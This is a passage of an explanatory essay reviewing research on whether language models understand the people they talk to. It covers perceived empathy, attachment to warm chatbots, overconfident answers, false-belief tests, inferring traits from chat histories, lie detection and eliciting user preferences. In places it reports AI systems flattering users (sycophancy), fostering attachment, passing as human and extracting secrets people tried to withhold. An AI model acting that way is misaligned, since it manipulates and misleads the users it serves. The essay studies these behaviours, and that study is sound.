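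Half of the agents had a supportive manner and half a contrarian one. The supportive agents followed fixed instructions to praise ideas, thank people and ask what they thought. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the supportive agents at 5.57, the contrarian agents at 4.87 and their human teammates at 5.47. The agents reacted to what their teammates wrote, but the supportive ones didn't need to know anything about those teammates beforehand to earn this much trust.

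People already exploit AI's ability to pass as human. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute of its own research, cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies as IT workers.

Passing as a particular person to people who know them takes more knowledge. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) call this task the Personal Imitation Game in *Who are you?*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, to build an AI that imitated their paper's lead author. They gave it his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, they also gave it 50 excerpts from an archive of 434,085 of his messages, spanning ten years.

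Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, a friend chatted with the AI and another friend, both pretending to be the author, and had to pick the real one. The friend picked the AI in seven. In 20 other rounds, the AI competed against the author, and the friends correctly picked him in 13. With so few rounds, guessing could have produced either result. Friends may also be bad at this task in general. In a separate experiment without AI, players picked the right friend over a human impostor in only 17 of 30 rounds.

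The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. They noticed that the AI overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. When one friend accused him of incompetence, the AI didn't answer back, though the author would have. Another friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI was given the same exchange and ignored the reference. It could copy his style from the archive, but its reply didn't reflect what the reference would mean to this friend. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their instructions may be partly to blame, because they told the model to stay on topic.

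### Seeming to understand and care

Researchers often divide empathy into cognitive empathy (grasping what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (wanting to help). Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) doubted that chatbots could share their feelings or care about them, but believed that chatbots could understand them. They credited a chatbot with understanding when its reply did more than repeat their words. They also valued replies that acknowledged their feelings, avoided judging them and didn't rush to offer solutions.

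Experiments usually measure this impression by asking people to rate a reply. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants rated how heard they felt after reading a reply. Replies from language models averaged 5.43, compared with 4.15 for human experts and 4.39 for other people. The models led the experts by 0.82 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a model's reply would be higher than a random rating of an expert's reply about 72% of the time. Participants also felt better able to cope after reading the models' replies. Participants gave these ratings right after reading, so the study doesn't show whether anyone later coped better.

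Part of the models' success probably comes from a reliable formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that people like models' empathic replies, though the replies follow a template. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, found a similar habit in arguments. They asked three older models to reply to posts from the ChangeMyView forum and try to change the writer's mind. A classifier then scored the replies for nine social signals, such as knowledge, similarity and trust. Nearly every model reply signalled trust in the writer, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second rarest signal among human comments that had actually changed the writer's mind. Even so, online workers who compared the two kinds of argument judged the model's more likely to change the writer's mind in 83% of cases. The workers were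 guessing how someone else would react, so this figure measures how persuasive the replies looked.

Studies differ on whether an AI label changes how people respond to a message. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants read relationship advice by a person or an AI, with a label that named the true author, the wrong author or nobody. They rated the AI's advice higher for overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, whatever the label said. However, 31% of them failed a check on whether they remembered the task. The researchers suspect that the label made too little impression, so the result is weak evidence that labels don't matter.

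People may also rate an AI's reply highly and still prefer a person, as Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht found in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). So we can't tell from someone's rating of one reply whom they would turn to in trouble.

Single ratings also don't measure what happens with repeated use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To control how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, the researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. Adding this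 pattern while the model wrote made it warmer, subtracting it made it colder and more formal, and the amount (the dose) determined how large the change was.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired somewhat of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

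Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the models. Each week, they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and the ratings averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with cold ones. The ratings rose over the month for every version, and faster for the warmer ones. The rise came mainly in the final week, so it may partly reflect participants' approaching loss of daily access. About 23% of all participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happened to one extra person for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking models had brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

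Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and were lower at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3, fairly close to that peak.

Feeling sad when a month of daily chats ends is a mild sign of attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can be meaningful, but that the studies don't show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

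Kirk and colleagues also asked people whether they felt connected to the model, felt understood by it and thought it was aware of their thoughts and feelings. Scores on these questions were 10 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, though they declined for all versions over the month. Some participants used a model that could read their earlier chats, while others used one that started afresh each day. Even to people whose model started afresh, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalised, so a warm manner was enough to make people feel that the model knew them.

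### Seeming sure

A speaker's confidence is useful to a listener if it matches how often the speaker is right. Researchers call such a speaker well calibrated. For example, about 90% of the answers a well-calibrated speaker gives with 90% confidence are correct. Few chatbots attach a percentage to their answers, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers can ask people for these estimates and compare them with the share of answers that are correct. If people expect 80 out of 100 answers to be correct and only 60 are, the wording has led them to overestimate the chatbot's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

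*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how well people judge the accuracy of models' answers. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer), people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence therefore contained some information about their reliability that was missing from their default explanations.

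Asking a model to state its confidence in words doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that models rarely expressed uncertainty unprompted, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. These error rates are out of date, because both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and newer models make fewer mistakes on most questions. But users of a newer model face the same difficulty if it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

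Length may also affect persuasion. If length alone makes people trust an answer, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI may have seemed sure of its case because its messages were long, even without words like "definitely".

A firm tone and a long explanation can raise a new user's confidence as easily as a regular user's, so the model doesn't need any information about the reader.

### Feeling understood and being understood

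A sympathetic sentence is evidence that a model has understood someone only if the model is more likely to write it when it has understood them than when it hasn't. Suppose a chatbot understands half of its users, and writes "I understand how you feel" to 98% of those users and 95% of the others. A user who sees the sentence should raise their estimate of the chance that the chatbot has understood them from 50% to only about 51%, because the chatbot writes it to nearly everyone.

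The user's feeling of being understood could still be better evidence of understanding than the phrase that helped to cause it, because users know their own situation and can compare the reply with it. But a model's manner alone can easily change that feeling. Kirk and colleagues raised it by 10 points by altering one model's manner, without giving it any more information about the user. The change might also have made the model better at reading people, which they didn't test directly, but participants found the warm versions no more helpful, so a large improvement is unlikely. Similarly, the human experts in *Empathy on Demand* presumably understood harassment better than the other human writers did, yet their readers didn't report feeling more heard.

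Agreement can also make users feel understood. Someone who complains about a manager may feel this way when a chatbot takes their side, whether or not their account is fair. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model puts agreeing with a user ahead of accuracy or the user's interests.

A model must read a message correctly to some degree to write an apt reply. Even a reply built from a template must include the right event and the right emotion, and the participants who credited chatbots with understanding wanted more than their own words repeated. Yin and colleagues found that their AI was better than people at detecting the emotions in a message, so some of the feeling of being heard probably comes from accurate reading.

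It is less clear how much a chatbot has to understand about someone to reply aptly. The woman who writes that she can't stand her job any more has already said that she is unhappy and why. A reply about how draining it is to dread each working day would suit her, but it would also suit someone who is bored, underpaid or being bullied. She might feel understood before the chatbot has learned that her manager shouted at her that afternoon, or that her savings would last two months. She would notice at once if the reply congratulated her, so feeling misunderstood is fairly good evidence that the chatbot has misread her. Feeling understood mainly rules out obvious errors like that one, and the chatbot may still have missed something she never mentioned.

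Researchers could swap replies to measure how much a model's reading of a message helps the user feel understood. Some users would get the reply a model wrote for them, and others a reply it wrote for someone else with a similar problem. If both groups felt equally understood, the topic of the message would have been enough. If users who got swapped replies felt much less understood, the model must have picked up something particular to each person. Even then, the ratings wouldn't show whether the model was right about what someone believed or wanted. To check that, researchers need a record of the person's actual beliefs, feelings or intentions to compare with the model's answer.

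## Inferring what people believe, feel and hide from what they write

The simplest way to get such a record is to write a story, because the writer decides what each character knows, and a question about a character's beliefs then has a right answer. Most early tests of theory of mind in language models used stories like this. Other tests use real conversations and chat histories, and compare a model's guesses with what people reported about themselves, what they wrote next or what other readers concluded.

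### False beliefs in short stories

The story of Sally and her marble is a false-belief test, because Sally believes something that the reader knows is untrue. Another common kind uses a misleading label. Suppose Priya finds a tin labelled "biscuits". Her brother has eaten the biscuits and filled the tin with buttons, but Priya hasn't looked inside. What does she think the tin contains? The right answer is biscuits. People who answer "buttons", as young children tend to, are reporting what they know instead of what Priya believes.

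By early 2023, leading models gave the right answer to many stories of this kind. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then changed small details. In one version, a bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent, so the character can see that it contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate.

A model can get the original story right by following a simple rule, in this case repeating whatever the label says. Moore and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in the Sally test. Classic versions of these stories appear in many psychology papers and textbooks, so they were probably in the models' training data. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, cite several studies that found such shortcuts in story-based tests. They also object that most of these tests cover only where an object is, while people in real conversations have to work out each other's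 attitudes and wishes.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a high score on familiar stories is still weak evidence of reasoning about beliefs.

### From naming a belief to using it

A model can also identify a belief correctly but then fail to use it. SimpleToM, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues first released in 2024, has three questions about each story. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The correct answers are that she doesn't know, so she will pay, and that paying is reasonable.

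GPT-4o correctly identified what the characters knew roughly 95% of the time, but it correctly predicted what they would do only 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. It correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only 15.3% of the time. This is far below chance, which suggests that GPT-4o was judging the characters by facts they had no way of knowing.

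Gu and colleagues then reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about what the character knew and prompted it to reason from there. Its accuracy rose to 93.5% on behaviour and 94.7% on judgements, so it could infer what the character knew but had not used that inference without help. A chatbot with this fault could tell a user that the seller of her used car hid the damage, and then blame her for not knowing about it.

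Models can also fail to recognize that a user believes something when the belief is false. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues gave 24 models statements in which a speaker said "I believe that" something was true, and asked whether the speaker believed it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

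The newer models in the study did much better when a third person held the false belief (95%) than when the user did (62.6%), so they could evidently represent a false belief. Perhaps they had learned to correct users' mistakes, and so answered whether the belief was true instead of whether the user held it. If a man says he believes antibiotics cure colds, a chatbot should correct him, but it is unlikely to change his mind if it doesn't first register that he holds the belief.

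Both sets of results come from models released by about early 2025, so they can't show that the best models of late 2026 have either weakness.

### Wishes that change during a conversation

Someone who is being persuaded may change their mind from one message to the next, unlike the character in a false-belief story, whose belief usually stays the same to the end. An attentive persuader will want to notice these changes. Yu and colleagues tested whether models could follow them in 525 conversations that a language model had written for an earlier dataset.

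In one of them, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but she would rather go shopping. He tells her about the rare plants. She says this sounds interesting but may not be worth giving up shopping for, which counts as neutral. He then tells her about the expert guides. She calls this intriguing but says she still wants to go shopping, which counts as unlikely to join. In the table, Bob and Alice stand for all the persuaders and listeners.

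| Question | Guessing (%) | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Bob want Alice to come? | 50 | 98.8 | 100 |
| How likely is Alice to come at this point? | 33.3 | 50.1 | 84.6 |
| What does Bob think Alice's attitude is? | 25 | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| What does Alice intend by her reply? | 25 | 88.8 | 94.5 |
| Which tactic will Bob use next? | 25 | 73.0 | 86.8 |

GPT-4o did nearly as well as people at identifying what Bob wants, which never changes, and what Alice meant by a single reply. It did badly at judging how willing she was, scoring about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, while people scored about three quarters of the way. InternLM-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, got 71.5%, so size doesn't explain the failure. Alice's replies mix polite interest with refusal, and GPT-4o may have given too much weight to the politeness.

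All eight models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at tracking a listener's views. But GPT-4o is also one of the models that changed people's opinions in the *Levers* study. If it was as poor at judging real listeners as it was at judging Alice, it persuaded them without reliably detecting whether their opinions were changing.

### Recognising a state of mind and forecasting what follows

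Recognising what someone thinks or feels from what they have just said is easier than predicting what they will say next. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using conversations between real people in counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising.

In the recognition task, a model read an excerpt of about 200 words and chose which of four descriptions matched a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge, or trust in the other person. In the forecasting task, the model was given the correct descriptions of all six mental states, but not the conversation, and chose which of four continuations came next. For example, a client who doubts that he drinks too much, feels irritated and distrusts his counsellor is more likely to change the subject than to ask for advice.

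Most of the 14 models recognised the right state at least 80% of the time, though they were less accurate on trust. In forecasting, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 83%.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can label a state of mind but can't reason from it. Their results suggest this, but the forecasting scores probably make the problem look worse than it is.

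- A model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Scores below that mean that something about the wrong continuations attracted the models, so the result depends partly on how GPT-4o, which the researchers used to produce the options, had written them.
- People found the questions hard too. The researchers had human checkers go through every question and kept only those with a clear answer. About 83% of the recognition questions survived, but only 54% of the forecasting ones.
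- A human expert answered every forecasting question correctly, but there were only 20. Someone who is right 86% of the time would get all 20 right about one time in 20, so the expert may be only slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro.
- The models did better as the researchers gave them back more of the conversation. Yadav and colleagues withheld it because a model can pick the right continuation by matching its topic, without thinking about anyone's state of mind. That is a good reason for a diagnostic test, but a chatbot in ordinary use always has the conversation in front of it.

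When Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to weaker models, those models' scores rose by up to 76 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the skill can be transferred, but the weaker models may have simply read the answer in the reasoning.

In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict what type of message a user would send next. As part of their work on programs that imitate users, they sorted people's real messages to chatbots into six types: starting a new task, changing the current one, supplying information, correcting the chatbot, setting its role or tone, and accepting its reply and carrying on. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, could read a message, its classification agreed with expert labels 87.9% of the time. When it had to predict the type of the next message from only the earlier conversation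 and a short profile of the user, it agreed 71.4% of the time.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Wang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.82 for recognising the type and 0.60 for forecasting it. Even at forecasting, the model was well above chance, unlike most of the models in DialToM, but its test was easier because it could see the conversation and had to predict only a broad type of message.

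Nobody could predict these messages perfectly. A person who has just received a holiday plan from a chatbot might thank it, ask for somewhere warmer, or complain that the plan ignores their budget. Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so it is unclear how much better than 71% a person could do.

### Facts that a chat history gives away

People also reveal things about themselves without meaning to. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had donated them along with their age bracket, gender and country. Much of what people disclose is explicit, and 34.5% of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender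 or religion, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to infer age, gender and country from the rest.

They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the people labelled as women, for example, who really are women. Recall is the share of all the women whom the model labels as women. Suppose there are 100 women in a sample, and a model labels 60 people as women, 50 of them correctly. Its precision is 50/60, or 0.83, and its recall is 50/100, or 0.50. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

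F1 = 2 × 0.83 × 0.50 / (0.83 + 0.50) = 0.63 (approximately)

F1 is always closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a high score by labelling everyone a woman or by labelling only the most obvious cases. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each group, with larger groups counting for more.

Llama's weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. All three were well above the scores it would have got by always naming the largest group. Language may have helped it infer country, since someone in this sample who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian.

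Accuracy differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Llama misclassified half of the women as men. It also misclassified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as Americans or Britons, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes behind its answers. It associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and up-to-date interests with youth.

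So the model was mostly guessing what kind of person usually writes such messages. The guess is right for a male programmer in his twenties, who may feel that the model knows him, but a woman who writes the same messages gets the same guess. The first 5% of a conversation history contained most of the information about gender and country, so months of further conversation added little about either.

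For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had records of Google searches and of YouTube searches and viewing. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while conversations with ChatGPT revealed more about age, education and voting preference.

Knowing such facts may not help a persuader much. In the *Levers* study, giving models this kind of personal information, so that they didn't have to infer it, made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. The information might be more useful to a company choosing which advertisement to show someone.

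### What people try to hide

Because liars choose their words to mislead, lies are much harder for both people and models to detect than traits a writer isn't trying to disguise, such as the gender of a woman who writes about programming.

In the American game show *To Tell the Truth*, three contestants claim to be the same person, and a panel questions them to find out which one is honest. *To Tell The Truth* (2023) gave language models the text of 150 sessions. The best model picked the right contestant in 59 of them. Guessing would get 50 on average and 59 or more about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the model could detect lies at all. It tended to succeed in sessions where most of the panel had been fooled. In one of these, the impostors' detailed answers and tanned, athletic looks had convinced the panel that they were swimmers. The model had only the text, so their looks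 couldn't mislead it, and it identified odd details in their answers.

More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies of how AI influences people, with more than 80,000 participants. One used a guessing game with 5,060 conversations, in which the researchers told each person being judged either to lie or to be honest. Human guessers were right 53% of the time and the best general-purpose model about 57%, both only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. An open model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task was right up to 74% of the time.

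That last result shows that the conversations contained a good deal of information that people and general-purpose models had missed. The fine-tuned model may have become better at noticing deception in general, or it may have learned how people tend to write when they play this particular game. Testing it on lies told for other reasons, such as those of job applicants or of patients who play down their drinking, would help show which it had learned.

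The lead over people is also smaller for general-purpose models, the kind most people talk to now. They were only about four points better than the human guessers.

Models may do much better when they can talk to the person and choose what to ask. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen reports that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secret information in social deduction games with 16,000 participants. Participants had an incentive to withhold the information if they were talking to an AI, so the AI had to get them to reveal it, and passing as human presumably helped. If people simply told it the secret, it didn't need to infer anything. The result is therefore better evidence of skill at eliciting information and at self-presentation than at inference.

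### How much of the answer is in the text

These experiments use different scales, so their scores can't be strictly ranked. Roughly, though, models infer something well when the writer has put most of the answer into the text, and badly when the writer has kept it out.

Stated beliefs are the clearest case, because someone who writes "I believe" has supplied the whole answer. The models that failed did so because they focused on whether the belief was true, or didn't carry it over to the next question. People rarely state facts such as their country or gender outright, but these facts affect their word choice and topics across hundreds of messages. A model can use these signs to infer such facts as long as the writer resembles other people in the same group.

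People who write about their troubles usually show how they feel, and the emotional intelligence tests and Yin and colleagues' experiment suggest that models are good at recognising it. Predicting how someone will feel after reading a reply is harder. In Zamani and colleagues' forecasts, emotion was the hardest of the three for both Claude and the average student. Willingness may also be hard to predict, because Alice's polite replies show how she wants to treat Bob as well as what she wants to do.

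Low accuracy doesn't always mean that models do worse than people. General-purpose models are poor at spotting what people conceal, but so are people, and in AISI's guessing game the best model was slightly more accurate than the human guessers. GPT-4o was right about Alice's intentions far more often than any general-purpose model was right in that game, yet people judged her intentions more accurately than it did.

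People leave some things out of what they write without trying to hide them. The woman who asked whether to quit her job didn't mention her savings, and a model would have to ask her to find out. It could guess that many people in her position have little saved, but assuming the same of her would be like assuming that a programmer is a man.

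## Finding out what a user wants, and what mistakes cost

A tenant whose boiler has been broken for two weeks asks a chatbot, "Help me write to my landlord." The chatbot writes a clear, firm letter that cites the landlord's legal duties, sets a deadline and mentions withholding rent. The letter would suit someone preparing a legal claim, but this tenant's lease runs out next month and she hopes to renew it, so she needs a friendly note that gets the boiler fixed. Although the letter contains no errors, polishing it would not help her, because the chatbot guessed its purpose wrongly.

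A need like this is harder to infer than a fact such as her country. Her wording may reveal where she lives, but nothing about a broken boiler shows whether she wants to stay. She may not have decided. People often start with a rough aim and work out what they want when they see an option, as she might when she reads the deadline. The conversation can also change what she wants. If the chatbot mentions that some tenants get compensation, she may start to want it too. Researchers can check a guess about her country against a record, but the right answer about her needs may not exist until partway through the conversation.

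### Predicting which reply a person wants

One solution is to have people record what they want during the conversation. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real conversations between 11 American adults and chatbots, on topics such as money, friends and politics. The participants marked where their mood changed. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, once for what the chatbot had done and once for what they would have liked it to do. The chatbot then used those answers to write a second reply, and the participant wrote a third and compared all three.

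Eleven other models read the conversations turn by turn. They predicted the participant's answers to the yes-or-no questions and the participant's ranking of the three unlabelled replies. The table gives results for five of these models.

| Model | Pairs of replies in the right order (%) | What the chatbot had done (% right) | What the user wanted (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.6 | 84.3 | 76.7 |
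| GPT-5.5 | 53.8 | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| Mistral Large | 51.7 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0 | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 45.0 | 85.9 | 81.7 |

Opus 4.7 was the best of the 11 models at predicting preferences, scoring 0.646 where guessing would score 0.5. Lubrano and colleagues compared the models' rankings of three replies with the participants' own using Kendall's tau, which for three replies is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.34, while five models scored below zero, meaning they put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right order. Of those five, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored so close to zero that they were in effect guessing, and GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Grok 4 scored about −0.13.

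A model could get a negative score without misreading anyone's feelings. One of the three replies was the participant's own draft, which the participant presumably often liked best. A model that ranks polished prose above a quick draft would then put the replies in the wrong order.

All 11 models were better at judging what the chatbot had done than what the user wanted, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Opus 4.7 was the best at ranking replies but came last on the yes-or-no questions about what users wanted. Perhaps a model can answer many of those questions by knowing what people usually want from a chatbot, while ranking three sensible replies depends more on what the particular user wants at that moment.

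GPT-5.4 shows a similar split between recognizing what a user wants and recognizing which reply would provide it. Participants also chose from a list what they had been looking for in the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. GPT-5.4's choices overlapped with theirs more than any other model's did, but it ranked the replies slightly worse than chance.

In a small pilot by Lubrano and colleagues, three human annotators ranked the replies in seven of the conversations and scored 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722. Taking the best model's score on each conversation, which favors the models, gives an average of 0.665. The best annotator beat that average and the worst scored at chance, but three people and seven conversations are too few to show how people and models compare. The annotators did much worse than the best model at naming users' goals, though they may have ticked too few boxes.

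The pilot also happened to test how stable the preferences were. One annotator had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later they put only 60% of the pairs in the order they had originally chosen. This is one case, but if people often disagree with their earlier selves, no model could score close to 1, so 0.646 is better than it looks.

The sample limits the results too. One participant supplied 50 of the 200 conversations, and 119 of the 200 were with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. *AttuneBench* also measures which reply people liked, which isn't always the one they needed. The tenant, for example, might like the angry letter more even if the friendly note would help more.

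### Asking before answering

The chatbot could have asked the tenant what she wanted the letter to achieve. When Eyal and colleagues had partners predict each other's opinions, asking helped most. But models have tended not to ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

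When Su and Cardie asked models directly whether questions were ambiguous, most recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. But when given the questions to answer, the models almost always answered them. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers over expressions of doubt.

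The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness was just a tendency to say yes. The prompt also told them to answer, and a model could handle the Annie question well by naming all three actresses, which would count as answering rather than asking. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4.1, from 2025.

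Asking matters more when the user has several preferences. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models planned trips for simulated users who only hinted at what they wanted. A user who wanted a direct flight, for instance, might mention a packed schedule and a dislike of time in transit. The user gave a hint when the model asked about something relevant, or after several turns without progress. The model could also search a database of flights, hotels and restaurants before recommending one of each.

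On average, the recommendations satisfied all of the user's preferences only 20% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences by asking questions, but still only 26% of them. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many models repeated themselves or went off topic. GPT-4o uncovered slightly fewer preferences than Claude but made slightly better recommendations, so getting information from users and using it are at least partly separate skills. The reasoning model o3 also had trouble asking useful questions in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game.

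Qian and colleagues then let the models recommend several options of each kind and scored only the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% of the maximum to 71%, even though it uncovered only about half as many preferences as before. It did better by covering more possibilities, much as a persuader who makes 37 claims is likely to include one that works on a particular listener. This can help users. For example, a chatbot can offer the tenant a friendly letter and a firm one and let her choose, without understanding her situation. Offering several options works less well when there are too many combinations to list, or when the user can't tell which option is better.

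*UserBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier with users played by GPT-4o. Two newer tests use richer records. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests 54 models on the implicit preferences of 42 real users, drawn from traces of their daily lives. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents a user's full activity log, and the agents must infer preferences from it or recognise that they need to ask. Long records can themselves cause problems. Some specialised phone agents couldn't take in the whole log, and one that could often produced commands that the phone couldn't run.

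Questions don't help when users haven't formed a preference. *UserBench* assumes that every traveller has definite wishes but reveals them slowly. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people work out what they want, as well as ask them about it. In one of its simulated shopping conversations, a user wanted a plain A-line dress with no hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions in ten turns. Several were repeats, including checks that she wanted no pockets, and some were about features on which she had no opinion yet. It made progress only when it started describing actual dresses in detail, which gave her something to react to, and it found the right dress on the last turn. The tenant might likewise learn more about what she wants from a rough draft than from eight questions about her goals.

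### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Even when users know what they want, they often mention it bit by bit, and the model has to fit the pieces together. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting tasks with checkable answers into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has heard only about the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 may answer "three hours" and then have to give up that answer when it learns about the melting.

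Laban and colleagues found that, across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When the pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns. Spreading them out made the models' best attempts at a task only about 16% worse, but it more than doubled the gap between their best and worst attempts. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier answers.

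Repeating everything at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the full instruction, 59% when the pieces arrived over several turns, and 77% when a final message then restated every piece. It scored 91% when given the same pieces in a new conversation, so the earlier conversation still lowered its score by 14 points. A user whose chat has gone wrong may do better to restate the request in a new chat than in the same one.

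Newer models have the same weakness, though its size now depends heavily on the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of these tasks and tested eight models. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% over several turns. Some of the eight were small or old, but two recent models also lost a lot of accuracy on every kind of task except programming.

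| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns (%) | Claude Sonnet 5, one message (%) | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96 | 93 | 97 | 88 |
| School mathematics | 95 | 77 | 95 | 65 |
| Using software tools | 87 | 41 | 95 | 51 |
| Database queries | 94 | 43 | 94 | 42 |

Five quite different models, including these two, scored 42% or 43% on database queries over several turns. Such similar scores suggest a shared habit or some feature of the test more than a limit on each model's ability. Extra training raised the score of one of the five, Gemma 4, to 64%.

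Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when users think aloud. In some conversations the user suggested a change and then rejected it, so the task stayed the same. Accuracy fell by a further 8 points, and about 60% of the new errors contained the rejected suggestion. The tenant, for example, might ask whether to mention withholding rent, decide against it, and find it in the letter anyway. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points even when the user only asked two questions to clarify a requirement.

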